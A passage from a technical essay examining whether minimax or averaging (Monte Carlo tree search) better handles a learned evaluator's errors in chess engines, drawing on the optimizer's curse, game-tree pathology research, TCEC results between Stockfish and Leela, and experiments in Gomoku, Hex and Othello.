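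The engine starts a new search on every turn, from a position two plies further into the game. An overrated position at the end of a twenty-ply line can lead the engine to play the first move towards it, but the engine searches nine more times before the game gets there, and any of those searches can correct the evaluation. How much this helps depends on what the engine has already given up. It can often bring back a knight it moved to support an attack that turns out not to work, but it cannot undo a pawn sacrifice.

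Searching again helps least in a fortress that the network consistently overrates. Searches to depth 30 and depth 40 both end in positions that the network overrates, and the next turn's search starts from another one. The score drifts down as the fifty-move counter rises, and once the search can reach the limit, exact draw scores begin to replace the network's estimates. If the stronger side has a pawn move or capture that resets the counter without spoiling its position, the engine will tend to play it, and the overrated score returns. Otherwise the search eventually finds the draw, perhaps thirty moves after the engine traded a real advantage for the fortress.

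## What minimax and averaging do to evaluation errors

Captures, correction tables and repeated searches remove many of the network's errors before Stockfish compares the scores. The backup rule determines what happens to the remaining errors. According to the AlphaZero argument, minimax will carry the largest of them to the root. This prediction is based on the optimizer's curse, a general fact about choosing among uncertain estimates.

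### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high even if each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints their figures for independent, normally distributed errors. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54. The same calculation gives 2.04 for 30 options and about 3.2 for 900.

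To prove this, let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is at most that of j. The error for i, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least the error for j. Since j doesn't depend on the estimates, its error averages zero, so the error for i averages zero or more.

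If all the estimates are equally reliable and we know nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though that estimate is inflated. We choose worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because too many of the high scores come from the noisiest estimates. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with what we would have expected beforehand, without averaging over the options.

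The curse also depends on how the errors are related. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each of which an analyst overrates or underrates by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high only half the time, and the overestimates and underestimates cancel over many decisions.

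### Thirty moves and thirty replies

A search that picked the highest score among all its leaves would tend to choose positions the evaluator had overrated. Minimax takes the highest score only on our own turns, and the opponent's choices in between remove most of these errors.

Suppose we have 30 moves, the opponent has 30 replies to each, and all 900 resulting positions are equally good. The evaluator overrates each position independently with probability 0.001 and otherwise scores it correctly.

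| Rule | What makes the root score too high | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest of the 900 scores | The evaluator overrates at least one position | 1 − 0.999^900 = 59.4% |
| Minimax | For at least one move, it overrates the positions after all 30 replies | About 30 × 10^−90 |

Minimax overrates a particular move only if the evaluator overrates all 30 replies to it, which has a probability of 0.001^30, or 10^−90. If the evaluator scores even one reply correctly, that score is the minimum, so the overrated scores don't affect the move's value.

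Underrating positions does little harm here either. If the evaluator also underrates each position with probability 0.001, about 3% of our moves will look worse than they are, and the engine will wrongly reject them. But the root score will be too low only if this happens to all 30 moves, which has a probability of about 10^−46.

The effect is less extreme if every score contains a normally distributed error. The highest of the 900 scores is then about 3.2 standard deviations too high, while the minimax score is about 1.2 too low. The opponent's choice among 30 replies lowers every move's score by about two standard deviations, and our choice among 30 moves recovers part of that. Errors affect which move the engine picks only if they differ from move to move. The minimum of 30 scores varies about half as much as a single score, and the average of 30 varies about 18% as much, so minimax also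 reduces independent noise, though less than averaging does.

### When a single reply decides

Minimax does so well in this model because the opponent has 30 equally good replies. In chess, a bad move often has only one refutation. Suppose all 30 of our moves are bad, each because of a single reply, and the other 29 replies would leave us well off. A move then looks good if the evaluator overrates just the position after its refutation. There are 30 such positions, so the root score is too high with probability 1 − 0.999^30, or 3.0%.

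The effect of searching deeper depends on how many refutations each move has. Let e be the probability that the search mistakes a lost position, with us to move, for a good one. Suppose we have 30 moves in such a position, and each has r refutations that lead to other lost positions. The search makes this mistake if, for at least one move, it misjudges the positions after all r refutations. Searching two plies deeper therefore changes e to 1 − (1 − e^r)^30.

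| Search depth | One refutation per move | Two refutations per move |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 plies | 3.0% | 0.003% |
| 4 plies | 59.4% | 0.0000027% |

When each move has only one refutation, the opponent has no real choice of reply, and a four-ply minimax search is as prone to error as picking the highest of 900 scores. With two refutations per move, the errors almost disappear. A second good reply therefore reduces error more than a large improvement in the evaluator does.

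A theorem by Schrüfer, summarised in Levene and Fenner's *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*, covers trees that mix the two cases. In a model where every position is a win or a loss and has b moves, deeper search reduces the errors if the probability of having just one good move is below 1/b. With 30 moves per position, the threshold is 3.3%.

### Independent and shared errors

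The figure of 10^−90 also assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent, which they rarely are in chess. Most of the 30 positions after a move have nearly the same pawns and pieces. An evaluator that overrates an attack on the king will probably still overrate it after most of the opponent's replies.

Suppose that whenever the evaluator overrates one reply, it also overrates each further reply with probability 0.9. It then overrates all 30 replies to a move with probability 0.001 × 0.9^29, or about 0.005%, and this happens for at least one of our moves in about 0.14% of searches. If the error always covers the whole subtree below a move, this rises to 3.0% of searches, the same as with lone refutations. The opponent's choice then offers no protection, because every reply leads to an overrated position.

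Averaging does not remove a shared error either. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has an error with standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging 10,000 scores reduces the error to 1% of σ if the errors are independent (ρ = 0). If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging 100 scores reduces the error to 0.507σ, and no number of scores can bring it below 0.5σ.

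An error that affects all our moves equally does not change which one we choose. The damaging errors are shared by the positions below one move and absent below the others, and neither minimax nor averaging can separate them from a real difference between the moves.

### Game-tree pathology

Around 1980, several researchers tried to prove that deeper minimax search improves an engine's decisions, as chess programmers knew from experience. In their models, deeper search made decisions worse, a result that became known as game-tree pathology.

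*The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) includes an edited version of Beal's 1980 analysis. In his model, every position has the same number of moves and is either a win or a loss. The share of wins for the side to move is the same at every level of the tree. The evaluator seldom mistakes a win for a loss or the reverse, and its errors are independent of the true values. Beal concluded that scores from a fixed-depth search are slightly less trustworthy than the evaluator's own scores.

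The size of the effect follows from these assumptions. If a position is lost, every move leads to a win for the opponent, and misjudging any one of the b resulting positions makes it look won. If a position is won by only one move, misjudging that move makes it look lost. Positions with two or more winning moves are almost safe. With a small error rate, one ply of search multiplies the average error by

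b × k / (1 − k),

where k is the share of lost positions and satisfies k = (1 − k)^b. For b = 2 this is 1.24, and for b = 30 it is 2.6. An error rate of 0.1% thus grows to about 0.7% after two plies. With 30 moves per position, about 23% of the won positions in this model have only one winning move, well above Schrüfer's threshold.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved a stronger result for a family of infinite trees in which every position where the choice matters has m moves to positions of one kind (won or lost) and n to the other. The evaluator returns one of a finite set of scores, and its errors are independent and identically distributed. For almost all such evaluators and all but finitely many values of m and n, the probability of a correct decision approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper. This happens because all the moves become increasingly likely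 to receive the same score, leaving the engine to choose among them at random. The theorem stops applying once the search reaches the end of the game.

*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) uses simulations to compare two artificial games that differ only in how the board's squares get their values. In both, the players take turns cutting the board into b strips and keeping one, until a single square decides the winner. In the P-game, invented by Judea Pearl, every square has an independent random value. In the N-game, each move in the tree adds or subtracts a point at random, and the total along the path to a square decides its value, so neighbouring squares tend to have similar values. The evaluator scores a board by its share of favourable squares.

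The table gives the share of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, with seven moves left to play and 3,200 simulated games per setting.

| Search depth | P-game, b = 2 | P-game, b = 5 | N-game, b = 2 | N-game, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
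| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The P-game and the N-game have the same rules of play and use the same evaluator. In the P-game with five choices per move, each extra ply of search makes the decision worse, until a six-ply search solves the game, but in the N-game each extra ply improves the decision or leaves it no worse.

### Why chess mostly escapes

Deeper search clearly helps in chess. Kaindl's *Minimaxing* reports an experiment with Belle, a chess machine of the early 1980s. Its builder, Ken Thompson, played versions of it against each other that used the same evaluator but searched to different depths, from three to eight plies. Their ratings rose from 1091 to 2320, roughly 250 points per ply. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why the theorems do not apply.

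Nau's comparison of the two games supports the view that neighbouring positions have similar true values. A chess move changes the position only slightly, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. Beal later added this clustering of similar values to his own model, and deeper search then reduced the errors. Clustering makes it rarer for a bad move to have only one refutation, because most replies are likely to keep the opponent ahead.

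Pearl doubted that this settled the matter. He thought minimax may still amplify errors in ordinary games while other effects hide the amplification. He pointed out that a single stupid move can spoil almost any chess position. Kaindl answered that a full-width search tries stupid moves most of the time, so most positions it evaluates are already so one-sided that one more blunder would not change the result. But Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, tested minimax on the endgame of king and rook against king and found that the similarity of neighbouring positions and the many chances to blunder were not enough to explain its success.

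Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* removes the pathology from Beal's model without assuming that neighbouring positions are similar. It replaces wins and losses with real-valued scores and represents the evaluator's error as normally distributed noise. If the root is balanced, the positions just below it are nearly balanced too, and a small error can make a narrow loss look like a win. Further down, many positions are clearly won or lost, and the same amount of noise seldom changes which side appears to be winning. The evaluator therefore makes fewer mistakes about who is winning as the search gets deeper, although its noise stays the same. The pathology returns when the model allows only a few different scores.

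Luštrek also explains how minimax can reduce noise when two moves have similar values. If the evaluator scores the better move too low, an overestimate of the other move can offset part of the error. The higher of the two scores therefore tends to be closer to the true value than a single score is. This agrees with the smaller spread in the 30-by-30 model.

A third explanation is that evaluators become more accurate later in the game. This explains little on its own. Nau cites Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, the error would have to fall by more than half with every ply to avoid pathology. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) also found pathology in the P-game with two choices per move, even though the evaluator improves greatly near the end. With a one-ply search, it picks the winning move 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left and 95% of the time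 with three left. Yet with 15 moves left, searching 13 plies lowered the share of correct decisions to 50.1%. Kaindl saw no such improvement in chess evaluators. He argued, much as Luštrek did later, that deep positions are easier to judge because they tend to be one-sided.

The last explanation is that some games end early. When Pearl added endings at random levels of the P-game tree, the pathology disappeared, because the search could score those positions without error. In *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, Abramson (1985) likewise attributed the pathology to trees in which every win comes at the same depth, and removed it with an evaluator that recognises certain forced wins. Kaindl doubted that checkmates and stalemates could explain much in chess, because they usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions that the program Merlin searched at a world computer championship.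 Forced wins of material are far more common, though, and a search can detect them almost as reliably.

I would not call any one of the four sufficient, but similarity between neighbouring positions and scores with many possible values have the best support. Stockfish benefits from both, and its network returns hundreds of different scores between a balanced position and a clear win.

Pathology sometimes occurs in chess. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found it in parts of two chess endgames, in the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, and concluded that it is more common than researchers had thought. The programmer Gerd Isenberg, in a forum exchange with Koorn (*Pathology on Game trees*), suspected that it might also arise in quiet positions without threats, where a deeper search can replace a reasonable move because of tiny differences between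 distant scores.

### Searching over random numbers

Deeper minimax search can improve play even when the evaluations contain no chess knowledge. Beal and Smith (1994) gave each leaf of a chess search a random number as its score. With a one-ply search, the program played at random, but its strength rose rapidly with depth. According to Isenberg in the forum thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*, the program heavily beat an opponent that chose its moves at random, and its margin grew with depth.

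The optimizer's curse explains much of this result. The highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so a position where we have many moves gets a high score. For the same reason, a position where the opponent has many replies gets a low one. Suppose move X leaves the opponent two replies and move Y leaves 30. Each of the 32 replies is equally likely to have the lowest random score, so the lowest score follows Y in 30 cases out of 32, and a two-ply search chooses X 94% of the time. In chess, having more moves than the opponent is usually an advantage, and the search finds such positions even though the scores are random.

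Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this. Minimax over random scores is at least as likely to select move A as move B if A always leaves the opponent no more choices than B does, and always leaves us no fewer. They also showed that deeper search does not always help, so the result depends on how mobility works in the game.

The experiment suggests that the AlphaZero argument should not treat every error minimax selects as harmful. The experiment's scores consist entirely of error and minimax selects the extremes, and play still improves. But a program that beats a random mover may still be weak, and a real evaluator's errors could favour positions that are worse than they look.

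### Averaging on the same trees

In the original 30-by-30 model, averaging handles overrated replies worse than minimax does, though never very badly. If the evaluator overrates one reply to a move, the plain average for that move rises by a thirtieth of the error, while minimax almost always ignores the overrated reply. At least one of our moves gets this small bonus from averaging in 59.4% of searches.

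A lone refutation is a much bigger problem for averaging. Suppose 29 replies to a move are worth 1 to us, the refutation is worth 0, and the evaluator makes no errors. Minimax gives the move its correct value of 0, but the plain average is 0.97. If Monte Carlo tree search visits every reply once and then sends all further visits to the refutation, the average falls to 0.5 after 58 visits and to 0.1 after 290. In practice the search occasionally revisits the other replies, which slows the fall.

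Averaging does better than minimax if the evaluator misjudges the refutation itself and the search looks one ply further. Suppose all 30 of our answers to the refutation lose and are worth 0, and the evaluator scores each as 1 with probability 0.001. Minimax takes the highest of these scores, so it overlooks the refutation 3.0% of the time. One such error raises the plain average only to 0.03. This is the case in the AlphaZero argument. If the search also includes the opponent's next replies, minimax recovers when each of our 30 answers has several refutations, but the errors keep growing when each has only one.

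Nau also tested the product rule, which uses all the scores by treating them as independent probabilities of winning. When the opponent is to move, we win only if we would win after every reply, so the rule multiplies the probabilities. With 30 replies that each give us a 95% chance, the product is 21%. In the P-games, the product rule avoided pathology and chose the right move more often than minimax. In the N-games, the two were almost equally accurate. Yet when Nau played them against each other in 3,200 games, the product rule won only slightly more often. Levene and Fenner cite another comparison, in which minimax tended to do better than the product rule when the evaluator made few errors and worse when it made many.

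### When more Monte Carlo search makes decisions worse

Pathology is not limited to minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found it in UCT, the most widely used form of MCTS. At each position, UCT follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log n / m),

where Q is the move's average score for the side to move, n is the number of visits to the position and m the number of visits to the move. A larger constant c makes the search explore more widely.

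Nguyen and Ramanujan build artificial game trees from the root down, in which every position is a win or a loss. If the side to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. Every move from a winning position keeps the win when γ = 0, and only one does when γ = 1.

They prove that for γ = 1 and a large enough c, a bigger search makes UCT's decisions worse, even if the evaluator is perfect. The large c makes the search spread its visits evenly, so it fills the tree level by level. Immediately after a good move, the share of positions that are wins for us is 100%, and after a bad move it is 0%. When γ = 1, the difference between the two shares shrinks by a factor of b with each ply. With b = 30 moves per position, it is 1/30 after one ply and 1/900 after two. As the search grows, most of the scores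 it averages come from deep levels where the two moves look nearly the same, so averaging hides the difference between the moves even though every score is correct.

For a search of N positions, the theorem requires the exploration constant c to be at least √(N³/(2 log N)). This is about 330 for N = 100, which is very large for scores between 0 and 1. In the experiments, pathology appeared at much lower values of c. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran searches of 10 to 100,000 iterations on 500 games per setting. They drew the scores at random from the distributions that Stockfish 13's handcrafted evaluator produced for winning and losing chess positions.

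| Critical rate γ | Effect of more search on UCT |
|---|---|
| 1 | Worse decisions at every setting tested |
| 0.9 | Worse decisions mainly with many moves per position and wide exploration |
| 0.5 | Almost no pathology |

Alpha-beta search was pathological in these games too, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. In the P-games, however, UCT showed little or no pathology. The P-games were small because the whole tree had to fit in memory, but they included settings with five moves per position, where minimax has trouble. Either rule can get worse with more search, depending on the structure of the game, so these results don't show that one is better in general.

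Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess with 20-ply Stockfish searches. In 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was ahead. By this measure, chess should be prone to pathology under both rules, yet deeper search helps. The measure treats the slightest advantage as a win and leaves out draws, so it exaggerates how often one move decides the game. The model also draws each position's score independently, given whether the position is won or lost, while real evaluators give similar scores to similar positions and are more reliable when one side is far ahead. AlphaZero's search also concentrates on the moves its network proposes, so it should stay far from the even spreading in the theorem. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT shows pathology in real games.

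### What the AlphaZero argument has to assume

Averaging cancels the evaluator's errors only if they are largely unrelated across the positions below a given move. A non-linear network may well produce some unrelated errors, but it uses the same weights for every position, so a gap in what it has learned can affect a whole subtree.

Minimax carries an unrelated error to the root only if the opponent also lacks a second good reply with a correct score. The argument therefore holds only if there are many positions in which a single move decides the result, and the evaluator often misjudges them. In chess, many of these decisive moves are captures or checks, which a search can examine further before using the score. The errors that Silver and colleagues had in mind are more likely to involve quiet refutations.

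The averaging search also has to find the opponent's best replies early, and AlphaZero relies on its network to suggest them. AlphaZero's success may therefore be due as much to these suggestions as to the averaging.

In Luštrek's model, plain minimax makes better decisions as it searches deeper, even though the evaluator adds random noise to every score. This is a theoretical counterexample to the averaging claim, which is true only if minimax fails whenever an evaluator makes unrelated errors.

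## Matches and experiments comparing minimax with averaging

In Luštrek's model, minimax copes with an evaluator's scattered errors. Matches between minimax engines and averaging engines since 2017 give some evidence on whether this holds in real games, but they compare whole programs, which differ in much more than the backup rule. A few experiments, mostly in other board games, test this more directly by running both kinds of search with the same learned evaluator.

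### Stockfish against AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish 8 from the normal starting position. In another 1,200 games from twelve common openings, AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a score of 61%, or a lead of about 78 Elo points. Stockfish 8 had a handcrafted evaluator, so none of these games tested minimax over a learned evaluator.

Leela continued the AlphaZero design, and from the winter of 2018 it regularly met Stockfish in the finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Each final has 100 games with long thinking times. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the wins, draws and losses for every final Stockfish won. These are all the finals against Leela on that list.

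| Season | Year | Stockfish's evaluator | Stockfish–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2018–19 | Handcrafted | 50.5–49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | Handcrafted | 46.5–53.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | Handcrafted | 47.5–52.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | Handcrafted | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | 2020 | Mostly the network | 54.5–45.5 |
| 20 | 2020–21 | Mostly the network | 53–47 |
| 21 | 2021 | Mostly the network | 56–44 |
| 23 | 2022 | Mostly the network | 58.5–41.5 |
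| 24 | 2023 | Mostly the network | 52–48 |
| 25 | 2023 | Network only | 52–48 |
| 26 | 2024 | Network only | 57–43 |
| 27 | 2024–25 | Network only | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | Network only | 57.5–42.5 |

(Some lists give 58–42 for Season 24. Chessdom's count of 20 wins, 64 draws and 16 losses makes it 52–48, and Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, also gives Leela 48 points.)

With its handcrafted evaluator, Stockfish scored 198 points to Leela's 202 over four finals. With the network, it has scored 499 to 401 over nine, a lead of about 38 Elo points. But its winning run began with Season 18 in July 2020, just before the developers added the network in August. According to Sadler, in *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, that match was fairly close until halfway, when a burst of wins decided it.

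A single final is weak evidence of which engine is stronger. In a match with as many draws as Season 24, chance alone typically shifts a 100-game score by about three points, assuming the games are independent, so a 52–48 result could be luck. The nine finals together show that Stockfish was stronger, because the same calculation puts its total about five standard deviations above an even score.

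Not all of Leela's losses were due to its evaluator or search. In Season 28 it lost game 43 on time after a long series of aimless moves in a drawn position. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) attributes this to a probable bug in its time management. A draw in that game would have made the final score 57–43. Stockfish already led by eight points after 40 games, and Leela had won only two game pairs before the loss on time.

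Shorter events have been closer. Leela beat Stockfish 8.5–7.5 in the 2023 final of the eleventh TCEC Cup, a knockout event with faster games. Stockfish won the finals of the twelfth and fourteenth Cups by one win each, 10 to 9 and 12 to 11.

Stockfish's opponent in the latest final, in Season 29, was the newcomer Reckless rather than Leela. Stockfish won 59–41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. In the preceding Premier Division, each engine played 56 games, eight against each rival. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives Stockfish 35 points, Reckless 34 and Leela 31. A participant in the thread about the final noted that Leela had scored 50% in its eight games against Stockfish in that division. Blass replied, fairly, that the games were too few to count.

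The two engines are also close in Fischer random chess. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 ± 9 and Leela at 4080 ± 21. Leela ran its BT4 network on an RTX 5050, a cheap graphics card. Reckless led the list at 4101. These ratings use a separate scale and can't be compared with those for ordinary chess.

### The same search before and after the network

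Comparing Stockfish with its own earlier versions may be the most useful test of the AlphaZero argument. In August 2020 the developers replaced most of the handcrafted evaluation with a non-linear network and kept the alpha-beta search. The engine gained about 93 Elo points in short games, as an earlier section reported. It should have become weaker if minimax turned the network's spurious errors into blunders often enough.

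The full release gained more because the developers also tuned the rest of the engine to suit the network. According to the Stockfish 12 announcement, it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. Stockfish's score against Leela rose only from 53.5 in Season 18 to 54.5 in Season 19, but Leela had also improved, and a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

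Stockfish's switch to NNUE changed the evaluator but not the backup rule. It shows that, under minimax, the network's better evaluations helped more than its errors hurt. It can't show whether the network would have helped even more under an averaging search.

Stockfish has continued to improve. According to its announcement, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. Both gains include changes to the search as well as the network. Rivals improved in the same period, so Stockfish's lead over Leela in TCEC finals has not grown by nearly as much.

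### Different hardware, networks and tuning

Four differences between Stockfish and Leela could each account for a 38-point lead. The first is hardware. Stockfish runs on a CPU and Leela on GPUs, and there is no neutral way to match the two. Adding a GPU helps only Leela, while adding CPU cores mostly helps Stockfish.

The networks differ even more, because Leela's does far more arithmetic per position and also suggests moves. Volunteers have tuned Stockfish's search through billions of test games. Stockfish's network learns from Leela's scores, so the two evaluators aren't independent.

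These differences matter little for the averaging claim, because the existence of one strong minimax engine, on any hardware, can refute it. Determining which backup rule is better would require holding everything else fixed, and no TCEC final comes close to doing so.

Monty is an open chess engine that uses MCTS and runs on a CPU, as Stockfish does, so comparing the two removes the difference in hardware. Its project page, Monty (2025), describes separate training programs for a value network, which scores positions, and a policy network, which suggests moves. Its developers test changes by playing games, much as Stockfish's do, so Monty's networks have been tested in games with averaging and Stockfish's with minimax.

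Monty also learned without a stronger teacher. According to the notes for its first chess release, Monty (2024), the developers discarded an early version's networks and restarted training. The new data came from Monty's own games, played at first with every move equally likely and an evaluator that only counted material.

Monty's current strength is uncertain. In the thread *Beating the devilish MCTS engine*, ericlangedijk quotes a CCRL rating of 2945 but found Monty much stronger than that in games against his own engine. That rating is for version 1.0.0, from May 2024, and the tables Banks posted in September 2026 don't include Monty. In the same thread, Manev and Gursu call a recent version of Monty the strongest pure MCTS engine, ahead of Jackal 2.0.0, which "supposedly" plays at 3485.

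Stockfish's CCRL rating is about 3650 for games with 15 minutes per 40 moves. If the estimate of 3485 for Jackal is on the same scale, Monty is less than 165 points behind Stockfish, which would score at most about 72% against it. That would be a respectable result for averaging on a CPU, given how much more testing Stockfish has had. But the estimate comes from a forum remark that doesn't specify the scale, so its error could easily be larger than the gap.

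Gursu adds that MCTS engines play much worse than other engines in complex tactical positions. This is consistent with the earlier calculation about single refutations, but it is one user's impression.

### One network under both searches

In *Rapfi*, Jin, Duan and Hang (2025) used the same network with both minimax and averaging searches, as Michel had suggested for chess, but for the game of Gomoku. Two players take turns placing stones on a 15 × 15 board and try to get five in a row.

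Mixnet's design resembles that of Stockfish's network. It splits the board into overlapping lines of up to 11 squares. These lines have only 397,488 possible patterns, counting those cut short by the edge, so the engine computes the features of every pattern in advance and looks them up during play. A new stone changes at most 44 lines, and the engine updates only the features for those lines.

Jin and colleagues trained three sizes of Mixnet on 30.8 million positions from the self-play of Katagomo, a Gomoku program modeled on AlphaZero. Three quarters of each training target came from a larger network and one quarter from Katagomo's data. An averaging search had therefore helped produce the evaluator, as with Stockfish.

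When they gave both searches the same network and the same time per move, alpha-beta was clearly stronger. They explain this by speed.

| Mixnet | MCTS, playouts per second | Alpha-beta, positions per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 47,575 | 428,000 | 9.0 |
| Medium | 36,823 | 257,000 | 7.0 |
| Large | 18,401 | 104,000 | 5.7 |

A playout is one cycle of MCTS. Alpha-beta gains more from incremental updates, but that can't fully explain its higher speed, because conventional deep networks without such updates also ran 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast under alpha-beta. The two searches also count their work differently, and alpha-beta doesn't need a full evaluation for every position it visits.

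The experiment holds the network, the processor and the time fixed, but not the speed or the shape of the tree. Alpha-beta's whole advantage might come from searching several times as many positions. This hardly matters to an engine designer, since speed is a real benefit of depth-first search with a small network. But we can't conclude from the experiment that minimax is the better way to combine a given set of scores.

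Rapfi with alpha-beta was about 400 Elo points stronger than the CPU version of Katagomo, which corresponds to a score of 91%. It also won the 2024 Gomocup, a tournament with 55 programs. Katagomo was designed for GPUs, so these results are better evidence about performance on CPUs than about averaging.

Two smaller results from the same work relate more directly to evaluation errors. Jin and colleagues compared Mixnet with residual networks, the deep type that AlphaZero used, at equal search depth instead of equal time. The table shows each network's Elo gain over the small Mixnet when both used alpha-beta to the same depth.

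| Network | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Mixnet | 77 | 84 | 89 | 102 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 123 | 154 | 129 | 155 |
| Residual, 10 blocks | 198 | 251 | 247 | 270 |
| Residual, 20 blocks | 283 | 370 | 404 | 415 |

If minimax often carried a deep network's spurious errors to the root, the deepest network's lead over a shallow one should shrink as the search gets deeper and compares more scores. It grew from 283 points to 415. Mixnet is non-linear too and must make errors of its own, so the result doesn't show that the residual networks' errors are harmless. It does show that minimax could use a deep network's extra accuracy, and used more of it at greater depth. (The larger networks also suggest better moves, which may have helped the search.)

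Jin and colleagues also removed parts of Mixnet to see how much each contributed. Removing the module that groups local features before scoring a position made the small network's scores less accurate. As a result, MCTS lost 72 to 84 Elo points, depending on the time per move, and alpha-beta lost 70 to 81. A worse evaluator therefore weakened minimax no more than it weakened averaging. With the largest network, removing the module made alpha-beta slightly stronger, probably because the network then ran faster.

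Weakening the part of the small network that proposes moves reduced MCTS's strength by 143 to 150 points and alpha-beta's by at most 8. MCTS relies on these suggestions, while alpha-beta has other ways to order moves. MCTS without learned suggestions is therefore a much weaker opponent than AlphaZero's version, which matters for the experiments that follow.

### Minimax in a best-first tree

Alpha-beta and MCTS grow trees of different shapes, and this makes it hard to compare their backup rules. Unbounded minimax, which Korf and Chickering described in 1996, avoids most of the difficulty. Like MCTS, it grows a tree step by step and spends its time on promising lines. Each step has three parts:

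1. Start at the root and follow the move with the best current value for the side to move until the line reaches a position that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Score all the positions one move further on with the evaluator.
3. Update every value along the line by minimax.

A newly found refutation therefore lowers a move's value at once, while in MCTS the average falls only gradually.

A variant with a "safe" decision does the same search but, like MCTS, plays the move it followed most often instead of the move with the highest final value. A move that looks best only because of an abnormal score late in the search won't have been followed often, so the safe decision gives some protection against exploitation by search without averaging any scores.

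In *Minimax Strikes Back*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2021) tested these searches on Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each search used three networks in turn to play against Mohex 2.0, the Computer Olympiad champion from 2013 to 2017. The searches ran on one processor without a GPU. Each percentage is based on 1,000 games at the shorter time limit and 500 at the longer one.

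| Search | Wins with the three networks, 1.5 seconds per move | Wins with the three networks, 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded minimax, safe decision | 39%, 55%, 37% | 40%, 51%, 34% |
| Unbounded minimax | 32%, 51%, 32% | 36%, 47%, 28% |
| Alpha-beta | 31%, 43%, 28% | 28%, 30%, 16% |
| MCTS without an exploration bonus | 34%, 46%, 25% | 28%, 37%, 25% |
| MCTS with an exploration constant of 5 | 15%, 39%, 23% | 15%, 38%, 23% |

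The first and fourth rows come closest to testing the backup rule alone. Both searches use the same network and time, follow the line that looks best, and play the most-explored move. Minimax won between 5 and 14 percentage points more often. Apart from the backup rule, the searches differ in that unbounded minimax scores all the moves from a new position at once, while MCTS adds positions one at a time.

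Alpha-beta, which also uses minimax, did no better than MCTS overall and did worse with 10 seconds per move. The shape of the tree mattered at least as much as the backup rule. The alpha-beta search tested here looked at every line to the same depth, without the selective rules that make Stockfish's search narrow.

MCTS generally did worse as the exploration bonus grew. This also happened with networks that someone else's averaging search had trained. In Hex games between copies of Polygames, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero that Cazenave helped write, the version without the bonus won 73% of its games against a version with an exploration constant of 1 when both had 94 playouts per move. With 1,600 playouts, it won 65%. Without the bonus, MCTS sends more of its visits to the replies that look best, so its averages come closer to minimax values.

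Several features of the Hex experiment favour minimax. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave trained the networks to predict the results of minimax searches. The scores, which ranged from −121 to 121, also depended on how quickly a player would win, so averaging them may be a poor guide to who is winning. Their MCTS also had no learned move suggestions.

In a second set of matches, with the suggestions restored, unbounded minimax with the safe decision played against the full Polygames program. The matches used networks that had come first or second in a 2020 tournament. Each figure is the minimax program's share of wins in 600 games.

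| Seconds per move | Breakthrough | Othello, 8 × 8 | Othello, 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 46% | 94% | 79% |
| 15 | 35% | 71% | 71% |

In Breakthrough, a race to the far side of a chessboard, Polygames won most games once the minimax program had 5 seconds or more. Polygames also did better with more time in both forms of Othello. Silver and colleagues saw something similar in 2017, when AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from longer thinking. A longer minimax search may find more of the evaluator's errors, which would favor averaging. But Polygames and the minimax program used different networks, and Polygames could also have benefited more from its move suggestions as its tree grew. At 15 seconds, the minimax program still won in Othello against networks trained on 100 to 300 GPUs for about a week.

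### Twenty-two games

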